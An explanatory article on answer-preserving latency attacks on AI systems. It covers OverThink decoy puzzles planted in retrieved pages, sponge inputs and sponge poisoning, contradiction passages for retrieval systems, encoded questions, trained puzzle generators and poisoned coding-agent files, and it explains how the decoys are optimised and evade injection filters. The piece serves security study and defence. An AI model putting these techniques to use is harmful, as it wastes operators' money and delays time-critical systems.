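# Attacks that slow AI systems without changing their answers, and why accuracy tests miss them

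## What is an attack that slows a system but leaves its answers correct?

A latency attack aims to increase the computation, energy or time that an AI system spends on an input. Some latency attacks also ruin the output. Others are answer-preserving, meaning the output is still correct by the task's own measure but takes more of these resources to produce. Researchers have demonstrated latency attacks on language models that write out their working before they answer, and on vehicle camera systems, which have a fraction of a second to report what is on the road.

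In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model o1 five factual questions, each with retrieved text. The model answered all five correctly, using 751 reasoning tokens on average. (A token is a word or a piece of one; reasoning tokens are the ones a model generates before its answer, often hidden from the user.) They then planted a harmless but laborious puzzle, unrelated to the questions, in the retrieved text. o1 again answered all five correctly, with no trace of the puzzle in its answers, but used 13,555 reasoning tokens on average.

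Five questions is a small sample. In a worked example from the same paper, a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. Given the ordinary encyclopedia article as context, the model used 384 reasoning tokens and answered that nobody has. With a planted puzzle, it used 10,624 tokens and gave the same answer in slightly different words, so a user who checked the answer would have found nothing wrong with it.

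### Wrong, leaked or late

Security engineers classify attacks by the property the attacker damages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on machine learning this way. An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly and produce outputs that suit the attacker, as when altered pixels turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. A privacy compromise, which traditional computer security would call a breach of confidentiality, leaks restricted information, such as training data or a model's weights. An availability breakdown interferes with other people's "timely and reliable access" to the service.

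The o1 case is an availability attack because the definition of availability includes the word "timely". A correct answer is still an availability failure if it arrives too late to use or costs more than the operator can afford. NIST gives energy-latency attacks their own class under availability and notes that the attacker needs only the ability to send queries. That class is in the half of the taxonomy on predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The index for generative AI has no matching entry, but it lists indirect prompt injection among the ways to violate availability. Kumar and colleagues used this method, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the model retrieves and leaves the user's own message unaltered.

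Vassilev and colleagues count some kinds of training-data poisoning as availability attacks, along with attacks that slow a system. Poisoning can make a model too inaccurate to use, so researchers can't tell from the label "availability attack" whether a system's answers stay correct, and they have to check each attack separately.

### One expensive request instead of many cheap ones

The familiar way to deny people a service is to flood it with more requests, or larger ones, than the network and servers can take. Operators respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), points out that latency attacks do not need such volume. One well-formed request of ordinary size makes the model do a disproportionate amount of work. It passes rate limits because it is only one request, and size filters because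 it is not unusually large. In the o1 experiment, a simpler version of the planted text made the input about 4 per cent longer and the reasoning nearly ten times longer.

According to Gu and colleagues, the most similar attacks on ordinary software are hash-collision and regular-expression attacks. A hash table stores each item in a numbered bucket computed from the item's name, so finding an item usually takes about one step. If an attacker submits thousands of names that all land in the same bucket, the program has to search the whole bucket for each new name, and storing *n* names takes on the order of *n*² steps instead of about *n*. A regular expression is a pattern that a program checks text against, for instance to see whether a string is a valid email address. Many programs try one way to match, then back up and try another if it fails. With some patterns, a short string that almost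 matches causes the program to make a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the string's length.

Neither attack has to produce a wrong result. The hash table still returns the right record and the pattern checker still rejects the bad string, but both take much longer. Attacks that slow a system without changing its answers are therefore older than their machine-learning versions, and Kumar and colleagues name these earlier algorithmic-complexity attacks as their inspiration.

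Defenders can work out a hash table's worst case by reading its code, but they often can't do this for a neural network, because the length of its slowest path depends on behaviour the network learned in training. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively characterised. Most papers on these attacks report only the slowest input that a search found, and a slower one may exist.

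### Why the same system costs more on some inputs

To slow a system substantially, an attacker needs a stage whose workload depends on the content of the input. Many networks offer little opportunity for this. A plain image classifier, for example, scales every picture to the same size and runs the same sequence of layers over it, whatever it shows.

A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces a marker for the end of the output or reaches a maximum length, if the operator has set one. An input that leads the model to write ten times as much therefore takes ten times as many generation steps.

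Object detectors, the networks that draw boxes around cars and pedestrians, can be slowed in a different way. A detector first generates many candidate boxes, often several around the same object, and then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. Common implementations compare boxes with one another, so the work grows roughly with the square of their number, and ten times the boxes can mean a hundred times the comparisons. In a vehicle, the remaining detections usually go to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across video frames. The tracker's workload grows with the number of objects it is following. Because it carries them over from frame to frame, a burst of false detections can keep slowing the tracker after the image that caused it has passed.

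Engineers design some networks to skip work. An early-exit network can stop and answer at several points, and on an easy input it stops at the first one where its confidence is high enough. Other designs discard uninformative parts of an image or send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. All of these designs use less computation on average than in the worst case. An attacker who makes every input look hard removes that saving, and Gu and colleagues note that the computation sometimes approaches or exceeds that of a conventional network that skips nothing.

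At each of these stages, according to the survey, some internal boundary receives more boxes, tracked objects or tokens than a normal input of the same kind would send it. Gu and colleagues call this intermediate-work amplification. It helps explain how an answer can stay intact, since the system may discard the extra intermediate items before it produces anything a user sees. In the o1 case, the roughly 12,800 additional tokens were in the hidden reasoning, and the visible answer stayed short.

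### Bills, deadlines and the amplification factor

A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate working before its final answer. The working improves results on hard problems, partly because the model can detect a mistake and return to the last sound step. Providers such as OpenAI do not show API customers the full working, but charge them for it at the same rate as the answer. At ten dollars per million output tokens, the price that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, 751 reasoning tokens cost less than a cent and 13,555 cost about 14 cents. The extra cost is trivial for one question but adds up when many people's questions retrieve the same planted page.

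Chatbots and browser assistants tend to be free or charge a flat subscription, so the company that runs the application usually pays for the longer reasoning, not the user. The user might notice a slower reply but has little reason to investigate if the answer is correct.

In a vehicle, the resource that matters is time. A deadline is the moment by which another part of the system needs a result, and slack is the time between the result's arrival and the deadline. If the planning software needs a list of obstacles within 100 milliseconds and normally has it after 60, the slack is 40 milliseconds. A slowdown no longer than the slack may do no harm, but a correct result stops helping once the deadline has passed. Gu and colleagues observe that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may be too late to act, depending on how far ahead it plans and what it does by default. They also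 give the examples of an assistant that takes thirty seconds to begin its reply and a battery-powered sensor that draws ten times its energy budget and runs out of power before its job is done.

Researchers usually report a slowdown as an amplification factor, which is the number of tokens, amount of time or amount of energy a system uses under attack divided by what it uses on a matched ordinary input. For o1 the factor was about 18, counted in reasoning tokens. The factor has to be reported with its unit, since the same attack can have different factors in tokens, seconds and joules. The baseline also has to be reported, because it affects the factor. The o1 baseline was a close match, using the same questions without the planted puzzle, while a comparison with an unrelated easy question would have overstated the attack's effect.

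### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) described such attacks in *Sponge Examples* and believed theirs to be the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning components of a system. A sponge example is an input that an attacker designs to make a system use as much energy or time as possible, without being longer than an ordinary input. The paper starts from the observation that chip and model designers optimise for the average case, which lets an attacker exploit the gap between the average and the worst case.

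The first of the two proposed mechanisms is to make the model handle more tokens. Language models have a limited vocabulary, so a familiar word may be a single token while an unfamiliar string breaks into many. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but with one letter mistyped it becomes seven, although it still has 16 letters. More input tokens mean more work at each step. If the unusual input also leads to a longer output, there are more steps too, and the two effects multiply.

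The second mechanism makes a chip perform multiplications it would otherwise skip. Many networks use an activation function that turns every negative value into zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zero activations therefore makes these chips do more work.

The first mechanism could be very strong on language tasks. For one English-to-German translation model running on a graphics processor, sponge inputs used about 28 times the energy of natural text of the same length and took about 24 times as long. The effect varied widely across tasks. Sponge inputs used about 4 times the energy for English-to-French translation, but only 1.1 times for short inputs to a grammaticality test. Random strings used 2.7 times the energy of natural text on the French model, so an attacker could get part of the effect without any optimisation.

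Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure translator, a live commercial service, without any knowledge of its internals. They kept every input to 50 characters and used response time as their only guide. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest sponge input took 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. This ratio compares the slowest request they found with the average normal one, and they could not see the service's caching or hardware, so it does not show how much a typical attack request would slow the service. Still, limiting the number or length of requests would not have prevented the slowdown.

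On standard image classifiers, sponge images raised energy use by only 1 to 3 per cent in a simulation of a chip that skips zeros. On real graphics processors, the difference was too small to observe reliably. Every image is scaled to one size, which fixes the workload, so an attack can add energy only by reducing how much the chip skips. For ResNet-18, one of the classifiers, natural images already used about 87 per cent of the energy that the simulated chip would need if it skipped nothing, so even an attack that prevented all skipping could have added only about 15 per cent. Later attacks on vision systems had far more room to add work when they targeted detectors and trackers, whose workload varies.

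These inputs did not have to leave the output correct, because the search scored candidates only on energy or latency. For the Azure translator, it found 50-character inputs that produced "translations" thousands of characters long, though the service still gave its output confidence scores above 0.9. Later descriptions are sometimes imprecise about this. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a paper on networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, describes the 2020 inputs in its related-work section as preserving the predicted class, but the 2020 objective did not require this.

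Later researchers added the requirement that answers stay correct. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model uses more energy on its inputs, and the analysis looks for settings that do this without lowering accuracy on validation data. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes a poisoned model that uses more energy and time, with an accuracy drop too small to notice. Kumar and colleagues made the requirement part of the attack's goal, which is to find the retrieved text that produces the most reasoning tokens on average while leaving the answer essentially the same and not setting off a prompt-injection filter. Their reason is that users see the answer and may report a bad one, but rarely see the reasoning or inspect the source page.

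## How does text planted in a document lengthen a model's reasoning?

In Kumar and colleagues' OverThink attack, the attacker plants a puzzle in material that other people's AI systems read, such as a web page, a code repository or a shared document. When a user later asks a question, the application fetches the altered material and passes it to the model with the question. The model works through the puzzle as well as the question, and the application's operator pays for the extra reasoning. The attacker has no contact with the user. They also don't need access to the model's weights, because they can prepare the text using ordinary queries to the target model or a similar one.

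To state the goal formally, let *q* be the user's question, *z* the original page and *z′* the altered one. *R*(*q*, *z*) is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates, which varies from run to run, and *a* and *a′* are its answers with the original and the altered page. The attacker wants three things:

- Longer reasoning: *R*(*q*, *z′*) ≫ *R*(*q*, *z*).
- A similar answer: *a′* ≈ *a*, with nothing in *a′* that refers to the planted text.
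- No alarm: a filter that screens *z′* for prompt injection does not flag it.

The latest version of the paper leaves the filter out of the formal statement and tests it by experiment instead. None of the three guardrail products tested flagged the text.

The planted text can slightly change the reply, for example in tone, but a user who never sees the clean reply has nothing to compare it with.

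### Why an easy puzzle can cost more than a hard one

Models tend to reason longer about tasks that look demanding. A decoy problem exploits this by giving the model a second, laborious task. Kumar and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to how much reasoning it draws from a model, so the hardest problem available may not be the best decoy.

The experiments tested six kinds of decoy on o1, the smaller o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Sudoku puzzles took the most reasoning tokens, averaging 21,080 across the three models, followed by Markov decision processes at 14,932. A Markov decision process is a set of states with rewards and probabilities of moving between them, and solving one means repeatedly recomputing each state's value from the others until the values stop changing. Visual-pattern puzzles from the ARC benchmark took 11,200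 tokens. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923, though most trained mathematicians would fail to solve them under exam conditions. Questions from SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, took 2,030, and a set of quantum problems took 1,464.

One hypothesis is that a planted problem lengthens reasoning more when the model can check its own steps. A Sudoku has dozens of small moves, and each one either obeys the rules or breaks them. When a check fails, the model goes back and tries again, which generates more tokens. On an olympiad problem, the model often can't tell whether a step is sound, so it has less reason to go back and settles on an answer sooner.

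Some of the paper's reasoning traces fit this account. With one overly complicated decoy, the model wrote that the full solution was too long, assumed that the results agreed and moved on. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), which studies robots that read text in view of their cameras, reports that text reliably lengthens generation only when it makes the task seem to need more reasoning. Neither result isolates checkability as the cause. Sudoku and olympiad problems also differ in length, format and how often they appear in training data, and Kumar and colleagues did not vary these factors separately.

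### Finding a costly decoy and placing it

Two puzzles of the same kind can differ greatly in how many reasoning tokens they make a model use, so the attacker searches for the ones that use the most. A language model writes variations on the decoys that have produced the longest reasoning so far. The attacker runs each variation several times on a stand-in question, because the token count varies between runs, and uses the best variations to start the next round. The search has to divide a limited number of runs between retesting decoys that already look good and trying unfamiliar ones. It needs only token counts, which suits this attack because there is no target sentence for the model to produce, and most methods of optimising hostile prompts require one.

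An attacker can insert the finished decoy into a page in two ways. A general insertion doesn't refer to the page's subject, so the attacker can copy the same text into thousands of pages without knowing what users will ask. But a puzzle about abstract states looks out of place in an article about Mars, and a filter designed for such puzzles can find it. A page-specific insertion presents the puzzle as part of the article's subject and makes important facts appear to depend on its solution. It takes more effort per page, but a filter that removes it may also remove information the user needs.

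Kumar and colleagues write that general insertions produce the larger increase, which holds for their worked example about Mars: 10,624 tokens with a general insertion and 5,888 with a page-specific one. Their comparison on fifty questions points the other way. The questions came from FreshQA, a benchmark of factual questions linked to Wikipedia articles. Before any search for costlier decoys, a general insertion raised GPT-5's average from about 560 reasoning tokens to 3,600, and a page-specific one raised it to 13,600. After the search the figures were 11,900 and 15,500. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same order, rising from 550 tokens to 6,300 with the best general insertion and 12,800 with the best page-specific one. (The paper gives GPT-5's baseline as 560 in one place and 640 in another; the printed factors, up to 27.7, fit 560.)

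The insertions that lengthened reasoning the most were also harder to hide. Each reply received a contextual correctness score of 1 if it stuck to the user's question, 0.5 if it mixed in material from the decoy, and 0 if it contained only decoy material. With the strongest page-specific insertion, GPT-5's average score fell from 100 to 90 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at 86 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 80 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 90 to 80 per cent. An attacker who wants to keep decoy material out of the answers may have to accept a smaller slowdown.

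### From five questions to nine models

The o1 result, a rise from 751 tokens to 13,555, comes from an earlier version of the paper and is based on five questions. In a matching five-question test, DeepSeek-R1 went from 711 tokens to 1,868 with one form of the attack and to 6,980 with another. The reported increases are 4.8-fold and 5.9-fold, but the reported token counts give 2.6-fold and 9.8-fold, so either the counts or the factors are wrong.

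The largest experiment covers nine models and uses a general insertion without the search, which would have cost too much at this scale. It uses 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD, and 150 from MuSR. Each SQuAD question comes with a short Wikipedia passage. Each MuSR question comes with an invented story several hundred words long, from which the model has to work out who committed a murder, where a character will look for an object, or how to divide people among tasks. Models may have learned many FreshQA and SQuAD answers in training, but they can answer a MuSR question only from the story. A language model judged the answers against the reference facts, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

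The table shows reasoning tokens in thousands and accuracy in per cent, first without the planted text and then with it. The MuSR columns show averages across the three kinds of story.

| Model | FreshQA tokens | FreshQA accuracy | SQuAD tokens | SQuAD accuracy | MuSR tokens | MuSR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.57 → 7.15 | 91 → 95 | 0.16 → 7.44 | 100 → 100 | 1.07 → 7.52 | 55 → 55 |
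| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 → 3.19 | 89 → 87 | 0.22 → 4.45 | 100 → 100 | 0.38 → 0.65 | 50 → 51 |
| o3-mini | 0.56 → 2.18 | 88 → 84 | 0.14 → 4.90 | 100 → 100 | 0.79 → 4.57 | 61 → 55 |
| o4-mini | 0.10 → 3.68 | 78 → 77 | 0.39 → 3.31 | 100 → 100 | 0.45 → 3.65 | 63 → 56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 → 3.61 | 84 → 80 | 0.15 → 2.94 | 100 → 99 | 0.92 → 5.41 | 61 → 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.45 → 5.82 | 76 → 72 | 0.16 → 6.12 | 97 → 97 | 1.48 → 5.92 | 61 → 59 |
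| Claude 3.7 | 0.34 → 1.71 | 78 → 83 | 0.14 → 2.87 | 97 → 98 | 0.66 → 1.86 | 65 → 61 |
| Grok | 0.96 → 10.59 | 73 → 70 | 0.44 → 11.73 | 100 → 90 | 1.35 → 11.12 | 66 → 65 |
| Mistral | 1.05 → 3.60 | 60 → 60 | 0.26 → 3.49 | 99 → 98 | 1.04 → 3.69 | 66 → 62 |

Grok's SQuAD baseline is approximate, calculated from the printed factor of 27. Two other entries look like printing errors. The factors printed for o4-mini, 9 on FreshQA and 36 on SQuAD, make sense only if its two baselines are swapped. Claude's token counts for two kinds of MuSR story are identical, including the input length. Contextual correctness stayed at 97 per cent or higher except for DeepSeek-R1 on two kinds of story, where it was 93 and 96 per cent.

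The paper's headline figure, a 46-fold increase, comes from o1 on SQuAD, where the attack raised token use from 160 to 7,440. The factor is this high largely because SQuAD questions need very little reasoning without the attack. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on every task in the experiment, because the decoy adds about the same amount of reasoning to each. On murder mysteries, where o1 already uses 1,300 tokens without the attack, the same planted text gives a factor of 6. The number of tokens added, between 6,400 and 7,300 for o1, is therefore a better measure of the attack's strength than the factor.

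DeepSeek-R1 is the exception on MuSR. The attack added fewer than 350 tokens to its reasoning on each kind of story, compared with more than 4,000 for the same attack on SQuAD. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness on such tasks but do not explain it.

They also conclude that accuracy held up across all models and datasets. This is mostly true for factual questions, although Grok fell from 100 to 90 per cent on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, accuracy fell by 2 to 14 points for eight of the nine models, with the largest drop in Claude, from 80 to 66 per cent. Each model saw only about fifty mysteries, so most of these drops could individually be due to chance, but so many in the same direction suggest that the extra work sometimes disrupts a long chain of inference. The average loss across all three kinds of story was about 3 points.

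OpenAI lets developers choose how much effort o1 spends on reasoning. The attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens from 350 to 4,940 at the low setting, and from 810 to 10,180 at the high setting. Under attack, o1 used about half as many tokens at low effort as at high effort, but the attack multiplied its token use by slightly more, about 14 times compared with 13.

### Other models, images and coding agents

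An attacker who can't query the target model can tune the text on another model. Text tuned on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than the 10.5-fold increase from text tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Other transfers were weaker. Text tuned on o1-mini lengthened o1's reasoning only 2.9-fold, compared with 18.1-fold for text tuned on o1.

The image version of the attack uses visual clutter instead of a puzzle. Kumar and colleagues took fifteen pictures of things like apples and cats, made versions with distracting additions such as an unusual art style or captions in another language, and asked models simple questions about the objects. Reasoning grew from 1,400 tokens to 3,800 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, from 900 to 2,000 for GPT-5, and from 1,200 to 1,800 for Claude Sonnet 5. These increases are much smaller than those from text, and easier to notice because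 Kimi's visible output also grew, from 2,400 tokens to 4,300. The researchers measured how closely the answers resembled those for the original pictures, and the scores were 0.82 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. They did not report accuracy, so the image results are weaker evidence that the attack leaves answers unchanged.

Coding agents read a lot of text written by strangers. In this experiment, the researchers planted decoys in README files, source code and skill files, which hold instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of job. They used thirty tasks for each type of file, such as writing a blackjack game, and each task had three automatic tests. The agents passed all the tests with and without the attack. With poisoned skill files, reasoning tokens rose from 722 to 9,175 for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, from 186 to 795 for Codex running GPT-5.4, and from 225 to 622 for Claude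 Code running Sonnet 4.5.

Counting only reasoning tokens understates the effect on agents, which sometimes wrote and ran extra scripts to solve the decoy. With a poisoned README, Claude Code used only 1.4 times as many reasoning tokens but 2.6 times as many output tokens, up from 2,495 to 6,464. Kumar and colleagues judge Claude Code the more robust agent based on its reasoning counts, but the output counts suggest that they overrate it. A developer can also notice the extra scripts, whereas a chatbot's extra reasoning is hidden.

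### Contradictions instead of puzzles

A planted document can also lengthen reasoning without containing a separate task. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) attacks retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever ranks the documents in a collection by their closeness to the user's question and passes the top few to the model. The planted passage is about the subject of the question, but it contradicts itself. Its statements give slightly different figures, each plausible under some way of counting. It also includes a rule about how many of the statements are true, and evidence that fits a different number. A model that tries to reconcile the rule with the evidence keeps rechecking, because no reading satisfies both.

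Three language-model agents produce the passage. The first designs a contradiction, the second turns it into fluent prose that stays close enough to the question for the retriever to rank it highly, and the third rewrites the style and keeps the versions that lengthen the target model's reasoning most. The contradiction causes most of the increase. For DeepSeek-V3.2, three conflicting statements raised the average from 1,549 reasoning tokens to 7,446, and a fourth raised it to 8,460. Changing the style added less for most models.

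Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. All the questions had numerical answers and required the model to combine several facts. The researchers planted one passage for each question.

| Model | HotpotQA tokens | HotpotQA accuracy | MuSiQue tokens | MuSiQue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 383 → 7,996 | 50 → 75 | 638 → 8,721 | 35 → 69 |
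| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 57 → 72 | 2,274 → 12,525 | 42 → 70 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 54 → 78 | 3,270 → 70,575 | 39 → 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 50 → 62 | 1,276 → 10,275 | 41 → 56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 72 → 81 | 970 → 5,164 | 51 → 70 |

The increases range from 5.3 times for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue to 24.7 times for Qwen-Plus on HotpotQA. Qwen-Plus also has the largest absolute increase, at over 50,000 extra tokens per question.

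The attack is supposed to leave answers unchanged, but accuracy rose in all ten cases, by as much as 34 points. The paper nevertheless describes it as comparable to the clean condition. The likely reason for the rise is in the paper's appendix, where one of the conflicting statements contains the reference value around which the passage is built. If that value is the expected answer, the attack gives the model the solution along with the contradiction. The search did not enforce correct answers either, since its penalty for passages that led to wrong ones was set to zero for most models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contradictions lengthen reasoning, but it can't show that correct answers would stay correct if the contradiction did not include the right number.

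The test instructions may also have contributed. They required the model to reason from the retrieved documents, check the result against its own knowledge, and reply with a single number. The instruction to check encourages the rechecking that the attack exploits, and a model that can reply only with a number cannot mention that the sources disagree.

### What the attacker has to control

OverThink's general insertion requires the least knowledge. The attacker needs permission to edit a page that a model will read, but doesn't need to know the question. The page-specific form requires knowledge of the page. For the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker must be able to add a document to the collection, know the question in advance, get token counts from the target model and, it seems, know the answer.

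A planted page can slow a system only if the system retrieves it. Kumar and colleagues put the altered text into the material supplied with each question, so their results describe what happens after retrieval. If only one question in a thousand brought up the page, 7,000 extra tokens would average out at 7 per question. An attacker can raise that rate by choosing a popular page, but more readers might then notice the stray puzzle. Zhang and colleagues included retrieval in their test, and the system fetched the planted passage every time. However, they had written each passage for a known question and checked its closeness to that question. Their perfect rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a public search engine would return a planted passage when the attacker has to guess the question.

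Other attackers control what the agent retrieves. *OTora* (2026) describes an attack that first induces an agent to open content the attacker has chosen, then supplies text that demands heavy reasoning. Execution time rose more than tenfold with no loss of task correctness. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker supplies the retriever model and leaves every document unchanged. The compromised retriever can prolong the search by influencing what the agent reads and therefore whether it searches again. This attacker doesn't need permission to edit documents, but the operator has to install the attacker's retriever.

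### Which generations of models researchers have tested

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. In their March 2026 survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues complained that research in this area seldom follows the problem from one generation of language models to the next. The latest version of OverThink begins to do so. Among OpenAI's models, it compares o3-mini, from January 2025, with GPT-5, from August 2025. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and GPT-5 used 3,600, about 1.7 times as many (the paper prints 1.3). Both had used about 560 tokens on the clean FreshQA questions, so the newer model reacted more strongly to the planted text in this comparison.

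For Anthropic's models, the count under attack rose from 1,710 with Claude 3.7 to 3,900 with Claude Fable 5, the newest model in this comparison, released in June 2026. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. However, they compare only the counts under attack. If Fable 5 also reasons longer about ordinary questions, some of the increase is not due to the decoy.

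## How do crafted prompts and poisoned training lengthen reasoning?

Reasoning models can write far more than a question needs even when nobody has planted a puzzle in their input. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), where DNR stands for "Don't Reason", presents 150 prompts that seem to need reasoning but have a short correct response, often that the question has no answer. Some prompts refer to a document that does not exist, some omit the fact they ask about, and some contain self-contradictory arithmetic.

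Given only these prompts, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini generated 3 to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, an older model with no separate reasoning stage, and were usually less accurate. The researchers built the set from examples that had already made models generate too many tokens, so the factor of 70 is weak evidence about everyday use. Answers shorter than GPT-4o's were also possible. When Bamgbose and colleagues gave a sample of the prompts to engineers and researchers at their company, 60 per cent of the replies had ten words or fewer, and average accuracy was 82 per cent.

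One prompt describes a recipe with 200 ml of milk. The batter takes 60 per cent and the rest is split equally between frosting and glaze, but the recipe also lists 70 ml for the frosting. An equal split would give each 40 ml, so the problem contradicts itself. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found the conflict early, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it. When instructed to avoid such traps, it gave the correct answer within 2,760 tokens.

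This suggests that finding a contradiction and stopping because of it are separate abilities. Results across the whole set point the same way. The researchers reran the prompts with instructions that included declining questions with no answer. Counting only answers that arrived within 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 0 to 76 per cent on the flawed maths problems, though only from 0 to 20 per cent on questions with missing information. Within the same limit, o3-mini never exceeded 12 per cent in any category. With the limit removed, both models beat GPT-4o on average, so o3-mini could reach the right answer but often needed more than 1,000 tokens to do it. (A language model did the scoring and agreed with human labels about 85 per cent of the time, so small differences in accuracy mean little.)

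Training may explain why models keep reasoning. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning accidentally rewards long, self-questioning responses when a model is uncertain. Standard maths benchmarks also assume that every question has an answer, so they give a model no credit for declining to answer. Neither paper tests these explanations by training a model differently.

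### Who sends the prompt

An attacker can exploit this tendency by sending prompts that lengthen reasoning from their own account, or by altering a query that somebody else sends. A correct answer matters for different reasons in the two cases, though papers on crafted prompts often treat them as interchangeable.

Preserving the correct answer is essential when an attacker alters another person's query, because that person reads the answer and may act on it. A wrong answer could harm them and expose the attack, and it would make the attack an integrity violation as well as a slowdown. When the attacker sends the prompt, nobody else needs the answer. The attacker may still want the exchange to look normal, because a provider that sees nonsense might block the account, but a plausible wrong answer would be enough for that.

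It also requires a correct answer to exist. An attack that rewrites a question into nonsense leaves no correct answer to preserve, although a researcher could still check the model's output for a statement that the question makes no sense, as Bamgbose and colleagues do.

### A question the model has to decode

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hides extra work inside the question. Computers store each character as a number. The attack replaces some of a question's characters with their numbers, written in bases other than ten, and adds a note explaining how to read them. The model has to convert each number to decimal, look up the character and reassemble the word before it can start on the question. The base varies between characters, so the model can't use the same conversion for all of them. The decoded question is identical to the original, so it has the same correct answer.

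The attack depends on the note, which is also its most conspicuous part. When the researchers left it out, Qwen3-32B used 5,347 tokens on a set of coding problems, almost the same as the 5,340 it had used on the unaltered problems. They think the model guessed the missing letters from the surrounding ones and skipped the arithmetic. Accuracy also fell, from 63 per cent with the note to 59 per cent without it.

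The researchers tested four models on two sets of competition maths problems (AIME) and two sets of programming tasks. The table shows the average number of tokens per response, including reasoning, before and after encoding. Brackets give accuracy in per cent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6,255 → 10,465 (80 → 77) | 5,680 → 9,913 (70 → 67) | 822 → 3,039 (93 → 95) | 1,540 → 4,094 (69 → 71) |
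| o3 | 7,407 → 11,041 (87 → 83) | 10,469 → 12,619 (90 → 83) | 757 → 1,928 (98 → 98) | 1,526 → 3,088 (61 → 65) |
| QwQ-32B | 13,691 → 15,796 (78 → 76) | 15,862 → 17,375 (72 → 66) | 2,892 → 4,780 (95 → 98) | 4,181 → 8,532 (67 → 63) |
| Qwen3-32B | 12,090 → 14,907 (82 → 80) | 15,362 → 17,527 (77 → 74) | 3,361 → 5,472 (98 → 98) | 5,340 → 7,685 (65 → 63) |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise their result for o3 on HumanEval, where responses grew about 2.5-fold and accuracy held. The largest increase in the table is 3.7-fold, for o3-mini on the same tasks. On the maths problems, responses grew by 10 to 75 per cent. These increases are smaller than those from planted puzzles, partly because the baseline responses are already long.

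Accuracy mostly held on the programming tasks, rising in five of eight cases, but fell by 2 to 7 points in all eight maths cases. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so o3's drop from 90 to 83 per cent amounts to two questions, but the fall in every maths case suggests that decoding does some damage. The researchers also tailored their choice of which characters to encode to the model and task, to avoid disrupting the question. An attacker who encoded characters without such care would probably preserve fewer answers.

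For comparison, the same experiments put a fixed decoy problem, of the kind Kumar and colleagues plant in documents, directly into the prompts. Its effect on length and accuracy varied by model and task. On HumanEval, o3's token use barely rose, from 757 to 787. On BigCodeBench, QwQ-32B's responses tripled in length and its accuracy fell from 67 to 15 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that strong models dismiss decoys and weaker ones lose track of the question. But o3-mini was a clear exception on HumanEval, where the decoy raised its token use from 822 to 9,096, three times as high as under ExtendAttack, while its accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

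Zhu and colleagues say their method can be used both in an attacker's own prompts and in text planted in documents. In their experiments, they encoded the questions themselves and included no retrieval step. An encoded document might have a weaker effect, since a model could answer from the readable parts without decoding the rest, much as Qwen3-32B did when it had no note.

### Short puzzles from a trained generator

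Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, consider only attackers who send their own prompts. The attacker has one or more flat-fee subscriptions, which limit the number of messages but not the computation behind each reply. The best prompt is short, reads like a normal request and triggers a very long response. They trained a language model to write such prompts.

Training the puzzle generator by sending each puzzle to a target model and rewarding the generator for longer responses would get slower as the generator improved, because better puzzles take longer to evaluate. In a demonstration with seven puzzles of increasing strength, the time per puzzle rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

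Liu and colleagues predict the length of a model's reasoning instead of waiting for it to finish. An open-weight model processes the puzzle once without answering it, and a small second network uses the model's internal state to estimate how long the reasoning would be. This takes about 0.2 milliseconds, however long the answer would have been. The predictions are rough. On puzzles outside the network's training data, their correlation with the actual length was 0.56, and they correctly identified which of two puzzles would produce longer reasoning 71 per cent of the time. That was accurate enough for training, which depends more on ranking puzzles than on exact lengths.

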